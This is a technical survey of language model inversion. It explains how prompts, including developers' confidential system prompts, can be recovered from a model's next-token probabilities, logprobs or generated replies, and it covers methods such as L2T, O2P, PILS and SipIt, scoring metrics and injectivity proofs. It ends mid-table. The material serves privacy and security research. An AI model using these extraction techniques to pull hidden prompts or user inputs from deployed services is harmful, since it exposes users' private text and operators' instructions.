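# How much of a prompt survives in next-token distributions and in generated text

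## What do models output, and how is prompt recovery measured?

Language model inversion is the reconstruction of a prompt from a language model's output. The prompt is the text that a model receives before it generates anything. From it, the model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, which it then uses to generate text. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) set out the task of recovering the prompt from those probabilities. Other researchers have since tried to recover prompts from several other kinds of output, and the results depend heavily on the kind of output used.

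An example with invented numbers shows why. Take the prompts "What is the capital of France?" and "Which French city has the most inhabitants?", and suppose that a model replies "Paris" to both. Its probabilities for that first word might be these:

| Next word | After the question about the capital | After the question about inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.930 | 0.900 |
| Versailles | 0.020 | 0.001 |
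| Lyon | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Marseille | 0.006 | 0.060 |
| all other words | 0.036 | 0.014 |

Both replies are "Paris", so the text alone doesn't show which question was asked. But in the table of probabilities, Marseille, the second-largest city, is ten times as likely after the question about inhabitants, and Versailles, once the seat of the kings, is twenty times as likely after the question about the capital. Someone with the table could make a decent guess at the question, and a real model's table has tens of thousands of rows.

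Privacy is the most practical reason to ask how much of a prompt can be recovered. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, describe networks in which several computers each run some of a model's layers, so the last computer receives the output but never the user's words. Accountability is another reason, because developers often want to protect their system prompts, the standing instructions they place before the user's message. Morris and colleagues argue that this secrecy hinders anyone trying to evaluate or regulate the service, and Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, advise against treating prompts as secrets. Prompt recovery also bears on the scientific question of what a model's output encodes. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and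 Hence Invertible*, proved that in idealised arithmetic different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to output probabilities. Recovery experiments test how much of that difference anyone can use to reconstruct a prompt.

### From prompt to text

A model first splits text into tokens, the units it processes, which can be short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. "What is the capital of France?" might become seven tokens. A model's vocabulary, of size $V$, is the set of all tokens available to it. Many of these experiments target Llama 2, an open model from 2023. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) lists vocabulary sizes of 32,000 for Llama 2, 128,256 for Llama 3 and 200,019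 for GPT-4o.

The model's layers turn the tokens into vectors and pass information between them, so that the vector at the last position depends on every token of the prompt. In its final form this vector is the hidden state $h$, a list of $D$ numbers, with $D$ far smaller than $V$. One matrix multiplication, $\ell = Wh$, turns the hidden state into $V$ raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities:

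$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{\ell_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Adding the same constant to all the logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities determine the logits except for that constant. The logarithms of the probabilities, or logprobs, contain the same information and are what commercial interfaces usually return.

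The whole list $p$ is the next-token distribution. In each generation step, the model calculates this distribution, a selection rule picks one token from it, and the program appends that token to the text. If that token is "Paris", the next step runs the calculation on the prompt plus "Paris". A 50-token reply therefore involves 50 distributions, all of which depend on the prompt, but the user of an ordinary chat service sees only the 50 chosen tokens.

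Greedy selection always takes the most likely token, so a prompt yields the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. This difference matters for recovery because someone with enough sampled replies could estimate the larger probabilities by counting. In the France example, a thousand greedy replies to either question would all begin with "Paris". A thousand sampled replies would begin with "Marseille" about 6 times after the question about the capital and about 60 times after the one about inhabitants.

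Temperature controls how varied the samples are. The program divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, and values near 0 make the samples close to greedy text. Zhang and colleagues sampled replies to user prompts at 1.5, because at a low temperature the model may keep returning the same text. One prompt asks which of solar energy, wind energy and coal is a nonrenewable resource. Three sampled replies all name coal and explain what nonrenewable means in slightly different words, and one labels coal "(D)" although the question had no lettered options. The researchers conjecture that such differences help an inverter.

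A model's output also depends on its training. A base model is trained only to continue text, so it might follow the question about France with another quiz question. A chat model is trained further to follow instructions and converse, so it would normally give the answer. Many of the experiments use both the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as target models, the models whose prompts the researchers try to recover. Scores for the two versions can differ widely.

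### Levels of access

An experimenter decides how much of the output the person recovering the prompt may have. Five arrangements recur:

| Access | What the observer holds | Typical amount |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution at one step | the probability of every token as the first token of the reply | 32,000 numbers for Llama 2 |
| Full distributions at many steps | the same for each successive token of the reply | 32,000 numbers at each of 16 to 64 steps |
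| Top-k probabilities | the probabilities of only the k likeliest tokens | 5 numbers per step if k is 5 |
| Many sampled texts | separate random replies, without probabilities | 64 replies |
| One text | a single reply | "Paris" |

Most methods train an inverter, a second model that learns from pairs of outputs and prompts to reconstruct the prompt. L2T, the inverter from Morris and colleagues, takes one full distribution as input. PILS, from Nazir and colleagues, uses compressed distributions from many steps, and O2P, from Zhang and colleagues, uses many sampled texts. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) uses one text.

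Partial access is common in commercial services. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2023 that one well-known interface returned either sampled text or the five highest logprobs. In *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), Skapars, Manino and colleagues cite documentation showing that OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek offer token probabilities to programmers. They also ran the most systematic comparison of access levels, varying the output length from 1 to 100 tokens and the number of visible logits per token from none to all 50,257. That comparison used a model with only 33 million parameters and prompts of at most three tokens.

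The five levels cannot all be ranked by how much information they contain. Full distributions at many steps include everything in the one-step distribution, the top-k probabilities and the greedy text. But neither 64 sampled replies nor one full distribution includes everything in the other, because the replies run for many words and the distribution covers unlikely tokens that might never appear in 64 draws.

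How many texts an observer can get depends partly on whose prompt it is. Ye and colleagues assume a single reply when the hidden text is a user's prompt, since the user asked once and the observer only came across the result. A system prompt stays in place for every conversation, so an outsider can send many messages and collect a reply to each. Choosing the questions gives the outsider a further advantage beyond the number of replies.

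The methods also differ in whether they need the target model's weights. SODA, the search method of Skapars and colleagues, needs them because it adjusts a candidate prompt step by step until the target model's output matches the observed one. Ye and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a copy of the target model. L2T, O2P and PILS need only its outputs. A comparison between SODA and a trained inverter therefore involves a difference in access to weights as well as in the kind of output each receives.

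### Scoring a recovered prompt

Morris and colleagues print some randomly chosen recoveries by the inverter L2T. For the prompt "What are the rules of a sit-and-go poker tournament?", it returned "What are the rules of a standard Texas hold'em poker tournament?" The scores below count each word and the question mark as one token. Real tokenisers split some words into several tokens, so a published score for this pair would differ a little.

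Exact match is the share of prompts recovered token for token, so this pair does not count as a match. The measure is easy to interpret, but scores fall as prompts get longer. An inverter that got each token right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would recover 77% of five-token prompts exactly but only 36% of twenty-token prompts. Skapars and colleagues therefore also report partial match, the proportion of tokens that are correct and in the correct position.

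Token F1 measures the overlap in individual tokens and ignores their order. In the recovered prompt, 9 of the 12 tokens occur in the original, so precision is 9/12, or 0.75. The recovered prompt includes 9 of the original's 10 tokens, so recall is 9/10, or 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82$, or 82 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, rewards unbroken runs of tokens. It takes the recovered prompt's single tokens, pairs, triples and runs of four, and finds what fraction of each occurs in the original. Here the fractions are 9/12, 7/11, 5/10 and 3/9. BLEU is their geometric mean:

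$$\left(\tfrac{9}{12} \times \tfrac{7}{11} \times \tfrac{5}{10} \times \tfrac{3}{9}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.53$$

That makes the BLEU score 53 out of 100. No penalty applies for length, because the recovered prompt is not shorter than the original. The 29-point gap between token F1 and BLEU comes entirely from the inserted words, which break up the runs of matching words.

Both scores give every token the same weight. Most of the overlap in the poker pair is the phrase "What are the rules of a", which would fit a question about almost any game, while the lost token specified the kind of tournament the user meant. The scores can be much more misleading than this. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, constructed an instruction for an agent to open a user's calendar, find the upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version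 telling the agent to refuse each of these things scored a BLEU of 59, while a faithful rewording in a tagged format scored 2.5. BERTScore, which compares tokens by their meaning in context, also ranked the refusal higher, at 97 against 87. This is a single example built to make the point, but it shows why a BLEU of 59 should not be read as "59% of the instructions".

Embedding cosine similarity is supposed to capture meaning. A separate model converts each prompt into a vector, an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

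$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert \, \lVert b\rVert}$$

Vectors that point the same way score 1, usually written as 100. The score for the poker pair can't be worked out by hand because it depends on the embedding model, but averages show how the measure behaves. On base Llama 2, L2T averaged a cosine similarity of 94.6, a BLEU of 59 and 27% exact matches. In the same experiment, Morris and colleagues had GPT-3.5 guess the prompts from a list of the most likely tokens and a few worked examples. It recovered none exactly and had a BLEU of under 3, but its cosine similarity was still 75.3. The measure therefore put only 19 points between a fairly good inverter and a near-total failure, on a scale that nominally has 100.

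Cosine similarity also stayed high in other experiments that recovered little of the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues tested O2P on user prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, BLEU fell to 2.5 but cosine similarity was still 84. Skapars and colleagues used a different embedding model, and a method that recovered no tokens still scored about 62. Because the score for a failed recovery depends on the embedding model, results are even harder to compare between papers. Nazir and colleagues dropped the measure from their evaluation of PILS, saying that scores tend to be very high and the metric looks saturated.

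Zhang and colleagues defend this score by arguing that someone who wants to clone an application needs a prompt with the same meaning and has little use for the exact wording. That is a reasonable account of what an attacker wants, but a score that starts at 62 or 75 gives too little information about how much of a prompt survives in an output. Exact match, BLEU and token F1 are better measures of that, despite their faults. Checking whether the recovered prompt makes the model produce a similar reply also gives too little information, because many prompts can lead to one response, as Suhail and colleagues stress, so a working substitute need not be the original.

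Papers also define these metrics differently. On the related task of recovering text from embeddings, *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) ignores capitalization and surrounding spaces when it counts exact matches, and computes BLEU over the whole test set at once. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) computes BLEU sentence by sentence, which can give a different figure for identical recoveries. In *PTP*, Suhail and colleagues report an exact match of 64.8 and a token F1 of 63.6 for one target model, and 35.1 and 33.1 for another. These scores are impossible under the definitions above, because every exactly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 can't be lower than the exact-match rate. Their figures can be compared with one another but not with those of other papers.

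### The test sets

Most inverters are trained on Instructions-2M, which Morris and colleagues assembled in 2023 from public collections of instructions. It has about 2.33 million prompts, most of them short. The average length ranges from 7 words in a mathematics collection to 32 words in the collection with the longest prompts. LaMini, a synthetic collection, supplies 1,826,928 of the prompts, or 78%, with an average of 20.7 words. The researchers held back 1% of the data for testing.

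A score on this held-out part reflects both how much information the output carries about the prompt and how well the inverter has learned what prompts in this collection usually look like. An inverter trained on many questions of one style can fill in "What are the rules of" from very slight evidence. Researchers test inverters on prompts from other collections to separate the two effects.

Two datasets serve this purpose: Alpaca Code, a set of programming requests, and Anthropic HH, a set of prompts from data on helpfulness and harmlessness. A typical Alpaca Code prompt asks for a Python script that averages the numbers in an array. Alpaca Code is distinct from Alpaca, a general collection that forms part of Instructions-2M. Anthropic HH prompts average 17.9 tokens, range from factual questions to requests for help with violence, and include a large amount of toxic content. Alpaca Code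 seems the milder test, since Instructions-2M already contains about 41,000 coding prompts from another source. Skapars and colleagues go further and use strings of one to ten randomly chosen tokens, so familiarity with ordinary prompts does not help.

All of these prompts are much shorter than commercial system prompts. L2T and O2P handle user prompts of at most 64 tokens, while the system prompts that Li and colleagues gathered from real services run to 4,000 tokens and more.

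## How much of the prompt does each kind of output carry in principle?

### One changed word

A model uses its next-token distribution only to pick the next token, and Morris and colleagues tested whether that distribution still reflects a word from much earlier in the text. For each of 100 Wikipedia paragraphs, they had GPT-4 replace one of the first ten words with a close synonym. They then ran both versions through base Llama 2 7B and compared the distributions at increasing distances from the replaced word.

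They compared the distributions in two ways. KL divergence takes the ratio of the two probabilities for each token and weights its logarithm by the token's probability:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The other measure writes each probability as a 16-bit number and counts the bits that differ. Far from the swap, KL divergence can fall to zero while some bits still differ.

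A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a swap doubles the probability of 1,000 rare tokens, from one in a million to two in a million each, and barely changes the rest. The KL divergence is then about 0.0003, while for the two questions about France in the first section it is about 0.10, over three hundred times as much. Yet the doubling of those thousand entries is easy to see in their bits. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure of whether the distribution still depends on an earlier word, though it is a good measure of whether the model will write something different.

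The bit count has the opposite weakness, because it registers any change, even a different rounding in the last digit. It therefore shows that the distribution depends on the swapped word, but not that anyone could work out which word it was.

### Different prompts, different hidden states

A hundred swaps can't show that every difference between prompts leaves a trace. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* supplies a general proof for the vector that the last layer produces at the last position of the prompt. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for this vector when a model with weights $\theta$ reads the prompt $s$. Then, with probability one,

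$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

A function with this property is called injective. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for text generators, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It assumes that every component is real-analytic, which roughly means smooth enough to equal a power series around each point. This condition allows common activation functions such as GELU but excludes those with a sharp corner. The starting weights must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training must use finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

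The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. A single setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors therefore rules out the first case. The researchers construct such a setting by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Random starting weights then have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same vector. Since the number of possible prompts is finite, the same holds for all pairs at once. Training preserves this result because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of weight space but cannot flatten it into a set with no volume.

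Two prompts with different vectors could still produce the same next-token probabilities, because a final normalisation and the softmax come after the vectors. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* extends the same argument to cover this case. The argument needs only one setting of the weights for which the two distributions differ, and the paper gets one by choosing the output matrix so that the two prompts have different most likely tokens.

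The argument would also work for the probability of a single fixed token, since a real number has infinitely many digits in which two prompts can differ. The theorem guarantees a difference but not its size, and a computer keeps only a few digits. As von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, the possible weights in floating-point arithmetic form a finite grid, so the assumptions about continuous distributions no longer hold exactly. The proof also doesn't cover clipping weights or gradients, or training at low precision.

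Whether real models give different prompts different vectors therefore has to be measured. The paper that proves the theorem also reports a test on 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed text collection. The test compared the final vectors of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted two vectors as colliding if they were less than $10^{-6}$ apart. It found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. A second test appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors. For Gemma 3 1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again with no collisions. There were also no collisions when the model's weights were stored at 4 bits.

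Von Strauss rounded the hidden states themselves, a harsher test. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 8-bit states produced no collisions, but 4-bit states produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Four bits allow only 16 levels for each number, and a few extreme values can stretch the scale so much that ordinary values share only a few levels. Von Strauss proves that rounding cannot merge any two states if it moves each state by less than half the smallest distance between any two.

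All these searches started from ordinary text and code. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, looked for prompts that a transformer has trouble telling apart. They prove that if information about position fades with distance, one more copy of the last token changes the final vector less and less as the sequence grows. This happens because attention takes weighted averages, and one more identical item hardly changes an average of many. In Gemma 7B, when a row of ones was about 50 long, adding another one changed the final vector by little more than the limit of machine precision. With random digits the effect appeared only at greater lengths, and a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

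This is compatible with the theorem, since the distance never reaches zero in exact arithmetic. But it means that 16-bit arithmetic can erase the difference between some prompts. The known cases are long repetitive strings, which are very different from the user prompts in most recovery experiments.

### Recovering the prompt from hidden states

If each prompt has its own vector, one could find the prompt by trying every possibility. For a 20-token prompt, GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about $10^{94}$ candidates. The algorithm SipIt, also from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, avoids this search by using the hidden states at every position of the prompt, not just the last.

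The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. SipIt tries tokens for the first position until the model produces the observed first state. It keeps that token and does the same for each later position. A 20-token prompt then needs at most 20 × 50,257 checks, or about a million. SipIt usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to order the tokens it tries.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, a tenth of which were random token sequences. It recovered every token, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. On Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, it recovered all 50 ten-token prompts, trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

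*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) also uses the last-layer states at every position of GPT-2 Small. SipIt tests real tokens at each step, whereas this method uses gradients to adjust a continuous vector until the model's state matches the observed one. It then looks for a real token near that vector. With 2,000 candidate tokens per position, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts from web text exactly. With 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps, it recovered 97.5%. In a test on 100 of these prompts, SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more thorough version of the gradient method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

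The errors were mostly on very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. GPT-2's vectors for frequent words lie close together, so a small leftover error is enough to select a neighbouring token. The vectors for names, technical terms and digits are farther apart, and those tokens were recovered almost perfectly. A wider search repaired most of the mistakes, which suggests that they came mainly from the search rather than from information missing from the states.

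Anyone who has the weights can also check whether the method recovered the right tokens, without seeing the original prompt. Feeding a correct token back into the model reproduces the observed state almost exactly, while a wrong one leaves an error that carries over to later positions. By the end of a prompt, the total error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for correct ones.

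Someone who sees only a model's output has much less to work with. The first distribution of a reply comes only from the state at the prompt's last position, so they have no earlier states to match one by one. The SipIt researchers say that exact recovery from this state alone is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work.

### From probabilities back to the hidden state

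An outside observer doesn't see even that one state directly, only the probabilities that the model computes from it. Very little separates the two. In the formula $\ell = Wh$ from the first section, let $w_i$ be the row of $W$ that belongs to token $i$. The logarithm of the softmax is then

$$\log p_i = w_i \cdot h - \log\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{\ell_j}$$

The sum is the same for all tokens, so it disappears when one subtracts the logprob of some reference token $r$:

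$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (w_i - w_r)\cdot h$$

Each such difference gives one linear equation in the $D$ unknown entries of $h$, so $D+1$ logprobs, including the reference token's, give as many equations as unknowns.

The three-token example from the first section, with logits 5, 2 and 1, can be solved by hand. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the rows of $W$ are (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Subtracting the third token's logprob from the other two gives differences of 4 and 1. The equations are therefore $2h_1 = 4$ and $h_1 - h_2 = 1$, so the three probabilities determine the whole hidden state, which is (2, 1).

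The equations have a single solution only if the $D$ vectors $w_i - w_r$ are linearly independent, meaning that the matrix $A$ with these rows has full rank. If the first row of $W$ in the example were (2, −1), the first equation would become $2h_1 - 2h_2 = 2$, which repeats the second, and infinitely many states would fit. Nazir and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem. Their inverter did better with $D+100$ randomly chosen tokens than with the first $D$ tokens in the vocabulary, some of which seem to have almost dependent rows.

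An observer without the weights doesn't know $A$ and can't solve for $h$. But the differences still equal $Ah$, the hidden state multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every prompt. An inverter can learn as well from them as from $h$ itself, and PILS uses them to compress each distribution. In Llama 2 7B, where $D$ is 4,096, the other 87% of the 32,000 logprobs follow from 4,097 suitable ones and add no information in exact arithmetic. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) had already stated that all the logit vectors a model can produce lie in a space of at most $D$ dimensions, however large the vocabulary.

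### Room for the prompt

A hidden state of limited precision can distinguish only a limited number of prompts. In Llama 2 7B, the state consists of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each hold 65,536 bits. Each token is one of 32,000, so it carries at most $\log_2 32{,}000 \approx 14.97$ bits. A 64-token prompt, the longest that L2T handles, therefore carries at most 958 bits, and the state has room for 68 times that. Possible prompts outnumber possible states only once prompts exceed about 4,380 tokens, and beyond that length some prompts must share a state.

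The same arithmetic gives an upper limit for other outputs:

| Output of Llama 2 7B | Most it could carry, in bits |
|---|---|
| Full distribution at one step | 65,536 |
| Five likeliest tokens with 16-bit probabilities, one step | about 155 |
| One greedy reply of 50 tokens | about 750 |
| One greedy token, such as "Paris" | about 15 |
| *For comparison: any prompt of 64 tokens* | *about 958* |

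The full distribution gets the same figure as the hidden state because the model computes the distribution from that state. Stored as 32,000 separate 16-bit numbers, the distribution would take up 512,000 bits, most of them redundant.

These figures are upper limits, and real outputs carry much less information. Many bit patterns never occur, and training doesn't directly reward a model for storing an exact copy of the prompt in its hidden state. Real prompts also take fewer bits to identify than the table allows for, because most 64-token strings are nonsense that nobody would type. The limits still rule out any method of distinguishing all 64-token prompts using only five probabilities from a single step, or only a one-word answer. The full distribution has enough capacity to distinguish them.

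### Probabilities against text

The first section noted that neither one full distribution nor a set of 64 sampled replies contains everything in the other. In exact arithmetic, injectivity settles the comparison all the same. Let $S$ be the prompt, $P$ the exact distribution at one step and $Y$ any other output, such as a reply, a thousand replies or the distributions at later steps. $H(S)$ is the observer's uncertainty about the prompt before seeing anything, and $I$ is the amount by which an output reduces it. If $P$ determines $S$, no uncertainty remains, and so

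$$I(S;Y) \le H(S) = I(S;P)$$

One exact next-token distribution already carries all the information about the prompt, so generated text can't add any. Distributions at later steps can't either, so if PILS recovers prompts better by using them, the reason must be that the numbers have limited precision or that the prompt is easier to recover from the later steps.

Greedy text can carry much less. When Llama 2 picks "Paris", the observer learns only that its logit was the largest:

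$$(w_{\text{Paris}} - w_j)\cdot h > 0 \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

The logprobs gave equations that determine the hidden state exactly, while these 31,999 inequalities only confine it to a region. Every prompt whose hidden state falls in that region gets the same first word. Further words narrow the set of possible prompts, but two different prompts can still produce the same full reply.

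Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. When the string reached a length of about 300, the model began to answer "one", which would be correct for a string with no zero. A hint that the digit might not be a 1 improved the answers considerably, so the model could still use the zero even when its reply didn't reflect it.

Sampled text falls in between, because repeated draws show how often each reply occurs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes what unlimited draws would be worth. Suppose an observer scores each candidate prompt $s$ by how improbable it makes the replies that the true prompt $s^*$ produced. On average the score is

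$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid s^*)}\left[-\log p(y\mid s)\right] = H\big(p(\cdot\mid s^*)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The first term is the same for every candidate. The second is zero only if the candidate gives exactly the same probabilities as the true prompt, and injectivity means that no other prompt does. Enough samples would therefore identify the true prompt, provided that they come from the full distribution at temperature 1.

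The number of samples needed to estimate a token's probability can be enormous. A token with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in a million draws, and estimating its probability to within about 10% takes around a hundred million draws. O2P reads 64 replies, and the chance that such a token is the first word of at least one of them is 0.006%. Morris and colleagues argue that the probabilities of such unlikely words contain useful information about the prompt. Experiments have to determine whether the length of the replies makes up for losing these probabilities.

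### What is present and what can be read

None of these results provides a way to find the prompt. Someone with the weights can check any guess by running the model on it, but Llama 2 has about $10^{288}$ possible 64-token prompts, too many to try. SipIt avoids this search by recovering the tokens one at a time, but there is no known way to do that from a single distribution.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* also shows how large the gap can be for text. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a system prompt about loving a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers, 10,000 times for each of four animals. In theory, the system prompt is the best possible explanation of those numbers. Their search method, SALVE, which uses the model's weights, found prompts that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven of the eight rival methods never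 named it. SALVE's prompts were paraphrases, such as a description of an assistant "with a profound love for cats". On the score described above, where lower is better, they averaged 0.437 on replies held back from the search, while the true prompts averaged 0.410. The original wording therefore fit the numbers better, but the search did not find it.

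## How much can be read back from one full distribution?

There are some $10^{288}$ possible prompts, too many to try one by one. Morris and colleagues instead trained an inverter, L2T, to generate the prompt from the distribution. For training data, they ran Llama 2 7B on more than two million known prompts and recorded the first next-token distribution for each. The trained inverter does not test any candidates on the target model.

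### How L2T works

The inverter is T5-base, a general-purpose language model with 222 million parameters. Its encoder reads a sequence of vectors, normally one for each token of a text, and its decoder uses the encoder's output to generate a new text. The model could already produce English before Morris and colleagues adapted it, so their training could focus on the link between distributions and prompts.

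T5-base works with vectors of 768 numbers, whereas a Llama 2 distribution has 32,000. L2T therefore takes the logarithms of the probabilities and cuts the list into blocks of 768. The first 41 blocks cover 31,488 tokens, and the 42nd contains the remaining 512 logprobs followed by 256 zeros. A small neural network turns each block into a new vector of 768 numbers, and the encoder reads the resulting 42 vectors as if they were a sentence of 42 words. With $d = 768$ and $p$ for the distribution, the whole procedure is

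$$c_i = \mathrm{MLP}_i\big(\log p_{\,d(i-1)+1\,:\,di}\big), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 42$$

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \ \mathrm{Dec}\big(x, \mathrm{Enc}(c)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{MLP}_i$ is the small network for block $i$, $c_i$ is the pseudo-word it produces, and $x^*$ is the prompt to which the decoder gives the highest probability.

The blocks group tokens by their number in the vocabulary, not by meaning. But each token's position is fixed, so token number 5,000, for instance, is always in the seventh block. Since each block has its own network, that network can learn what a high or low value at each position implies about the prompt. For the question about France's largest city, one network might detect a raised probability for Marseille and another a lowered one for Versailles, and the encoder could combine the two clues.

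The researchers trained the inverter on 99% of Instructions-2M, keeping the rest for testing, with a limit of 64 tokens per prompt. They went through the data 100 times, adjusting the inverter to make each true prompt more probable given its distribution. At 32 bits per number, one distribution takes up 128 kilobytes, so storing all 2.33 million would take about 300 gigabytes.

Morris and colleagues also tried other ways of feeding in the distribution in a smaller experiment, with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 as the target model, a 60-million-parameter inverter, and one million training prompts of up to 16 tokens. The standard design reached a BLEU of 38.5. Using logits instead of logprobs lowered BLEU to 29.9, even though logits contain at least as much information, since the probabilities can be computed from them. Projecting the whole distribution down to a smaller vector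 gave a BLEU of only 4.1.

### What L2T recovers

Morris and colleagues trained one inverter for base Llama 2 7B and another for the chat version. They tested both on the held-out part of Instructions-2M and on two collections that they had not used in training:

| Test set | Target model | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions-2M | Llama 2 7B | 59.2 | 77.8 | 26.6% |
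| Instructions-2M | Llama 2 7B Chat | 58.3 | 75.8 | 23.4% |
| Alpaca Code | Llama 2 7B | 46.2 | 74.9 | 10.5% |
| Alpaca Code | Llama 2 7B Chat | 44.4 | 73.9 | 8.2% |
| Anthropic HH | Llama 2 7B | 25.1 | 55.8 | 6.3% |
| Anthropic HH | Llama 2 7B Chat | 25.6 | 54.2 | 6.6% |

On Instructions-2M, L2T recovered about a quarter of the prompts token for token. The exact-match rates have standard errors of 2.7 and 2.8 percentage points, as expected from a test on about 250 prompts, so the 3-point difference between the base and chat versions could easily be due to chance.

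Morris and colleagues print seven randomly chosen recoveries. Two are perfect, including the question "What are the benefits of practicing mindfulness meditation?" Most of the others keep the subject but change the request. A prompt for an essay on "the importance of emotions in decision-making" was recovered as one for an essay on the importance of empathy. Another prompt asks what impact workplace policies have on reducing unconscious bias. The recovered version has nearly all the right words but reverses cause and effect, asking about the impact of unconscious biases on workplace policies.

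GPT-4, a general-purpose model, did far worse at the same task. Morris and colleagues gave it three worked examples and the 100 most likely tokens for each hidden prompt, with scores adjusted for how common each token is in general. In one example, the tokens include "Leon", "Leonard", "Madonna", "Michel" and "Renaissance", and the prompt asks who painted the Mona Lisa. A reader could infer the topic from such a list, but not that the prompt begins with "Suppose it's true that". On the chat model, GPT-4's guesses had a BLEU of 6.1 and a token F1 of 25.4, and none was exact. GPT-4 had three examples instead of two million and saw only 100 of the 32,000 probabilities, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of the shorter input.

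L2T never checks its answer against the target model. Morris and colleagues tried adding such a check because a similar one had worked well for recovering text from embeddings. They trained another inverter that receives the observed distribution, a first guess at the prompt and the distribution that the target model produces for this guess. The inverter should be able to learn how to correct the guess from the difference between the two distributions. On base Llama 2, it had a BLEU of 58.7 after one correction and 56.4 after five, so repeating the process did not help. The researchers suspect that the training examples were the cause, since most of the first guesses had a BLEU below 20 and the inverter had few nearly correct prompts to learn from. They also think distributions may be harder to use this way than embeddings.

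### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar models

Exact match fell by more than half on both outside collections. On Alpaca Code, token F1 dropped by only 2 or 3 points, so the inverter still produced mostly the right words but more often made at least one mistake in the prompt. It got many more words wrong on Anthropic HH, where token F1 fell by more than 20 points and BLEU by more than half.

The length and content of the Anthropic HH prompts don't explain this drop in scores well. The prompts average only 17.9 tokens, which should make them easier to recover. Many contain toxic requests, which a chat model might answer with much the same refusal, but the base model's scores fell just as far.

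Much of the apparent loss on Anthropic HH probably comes from surplus words that the inverter added, rather than prompt words that it failed to find. Its recoveries there averaged 39.5 tokens, more than twice the true length, while on Instructions-2M their lengths matched those of the true prompts well. If a 39.5-token recovery included every token of a 17.9-token prompt, its precision would be 17.9/39.5, or 0.45, and its token F1 could not exceed 62. The measured F1 averages are 54 and 56. However, 62 is not a strict ceiling for the whole collection, because a few extremely long recoveries may have pulled up the average length.

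An inverter also works less well on models other than the one it was trained on. Morris and colleagues applied the inverter trained on base Llama 2 7B to the larger base models, which share its vocabulary. Token F1 on Instructions-2M fell from 77.7 to 54.9 on the 13B model and 53.0 on the 70B model. Between chat versions it fell further, from 75.8 to 43.6 and 43.1. These models therefore share only some of the ways a prompt affects the probabilities, and an inverter has to learn those specific to each model from examples.

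### Why published figures for L2T differ

Three exact-match rates are in circulation for L2T on Llama 2 7B Chat and Instructions-2M:

| Source of the figures | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
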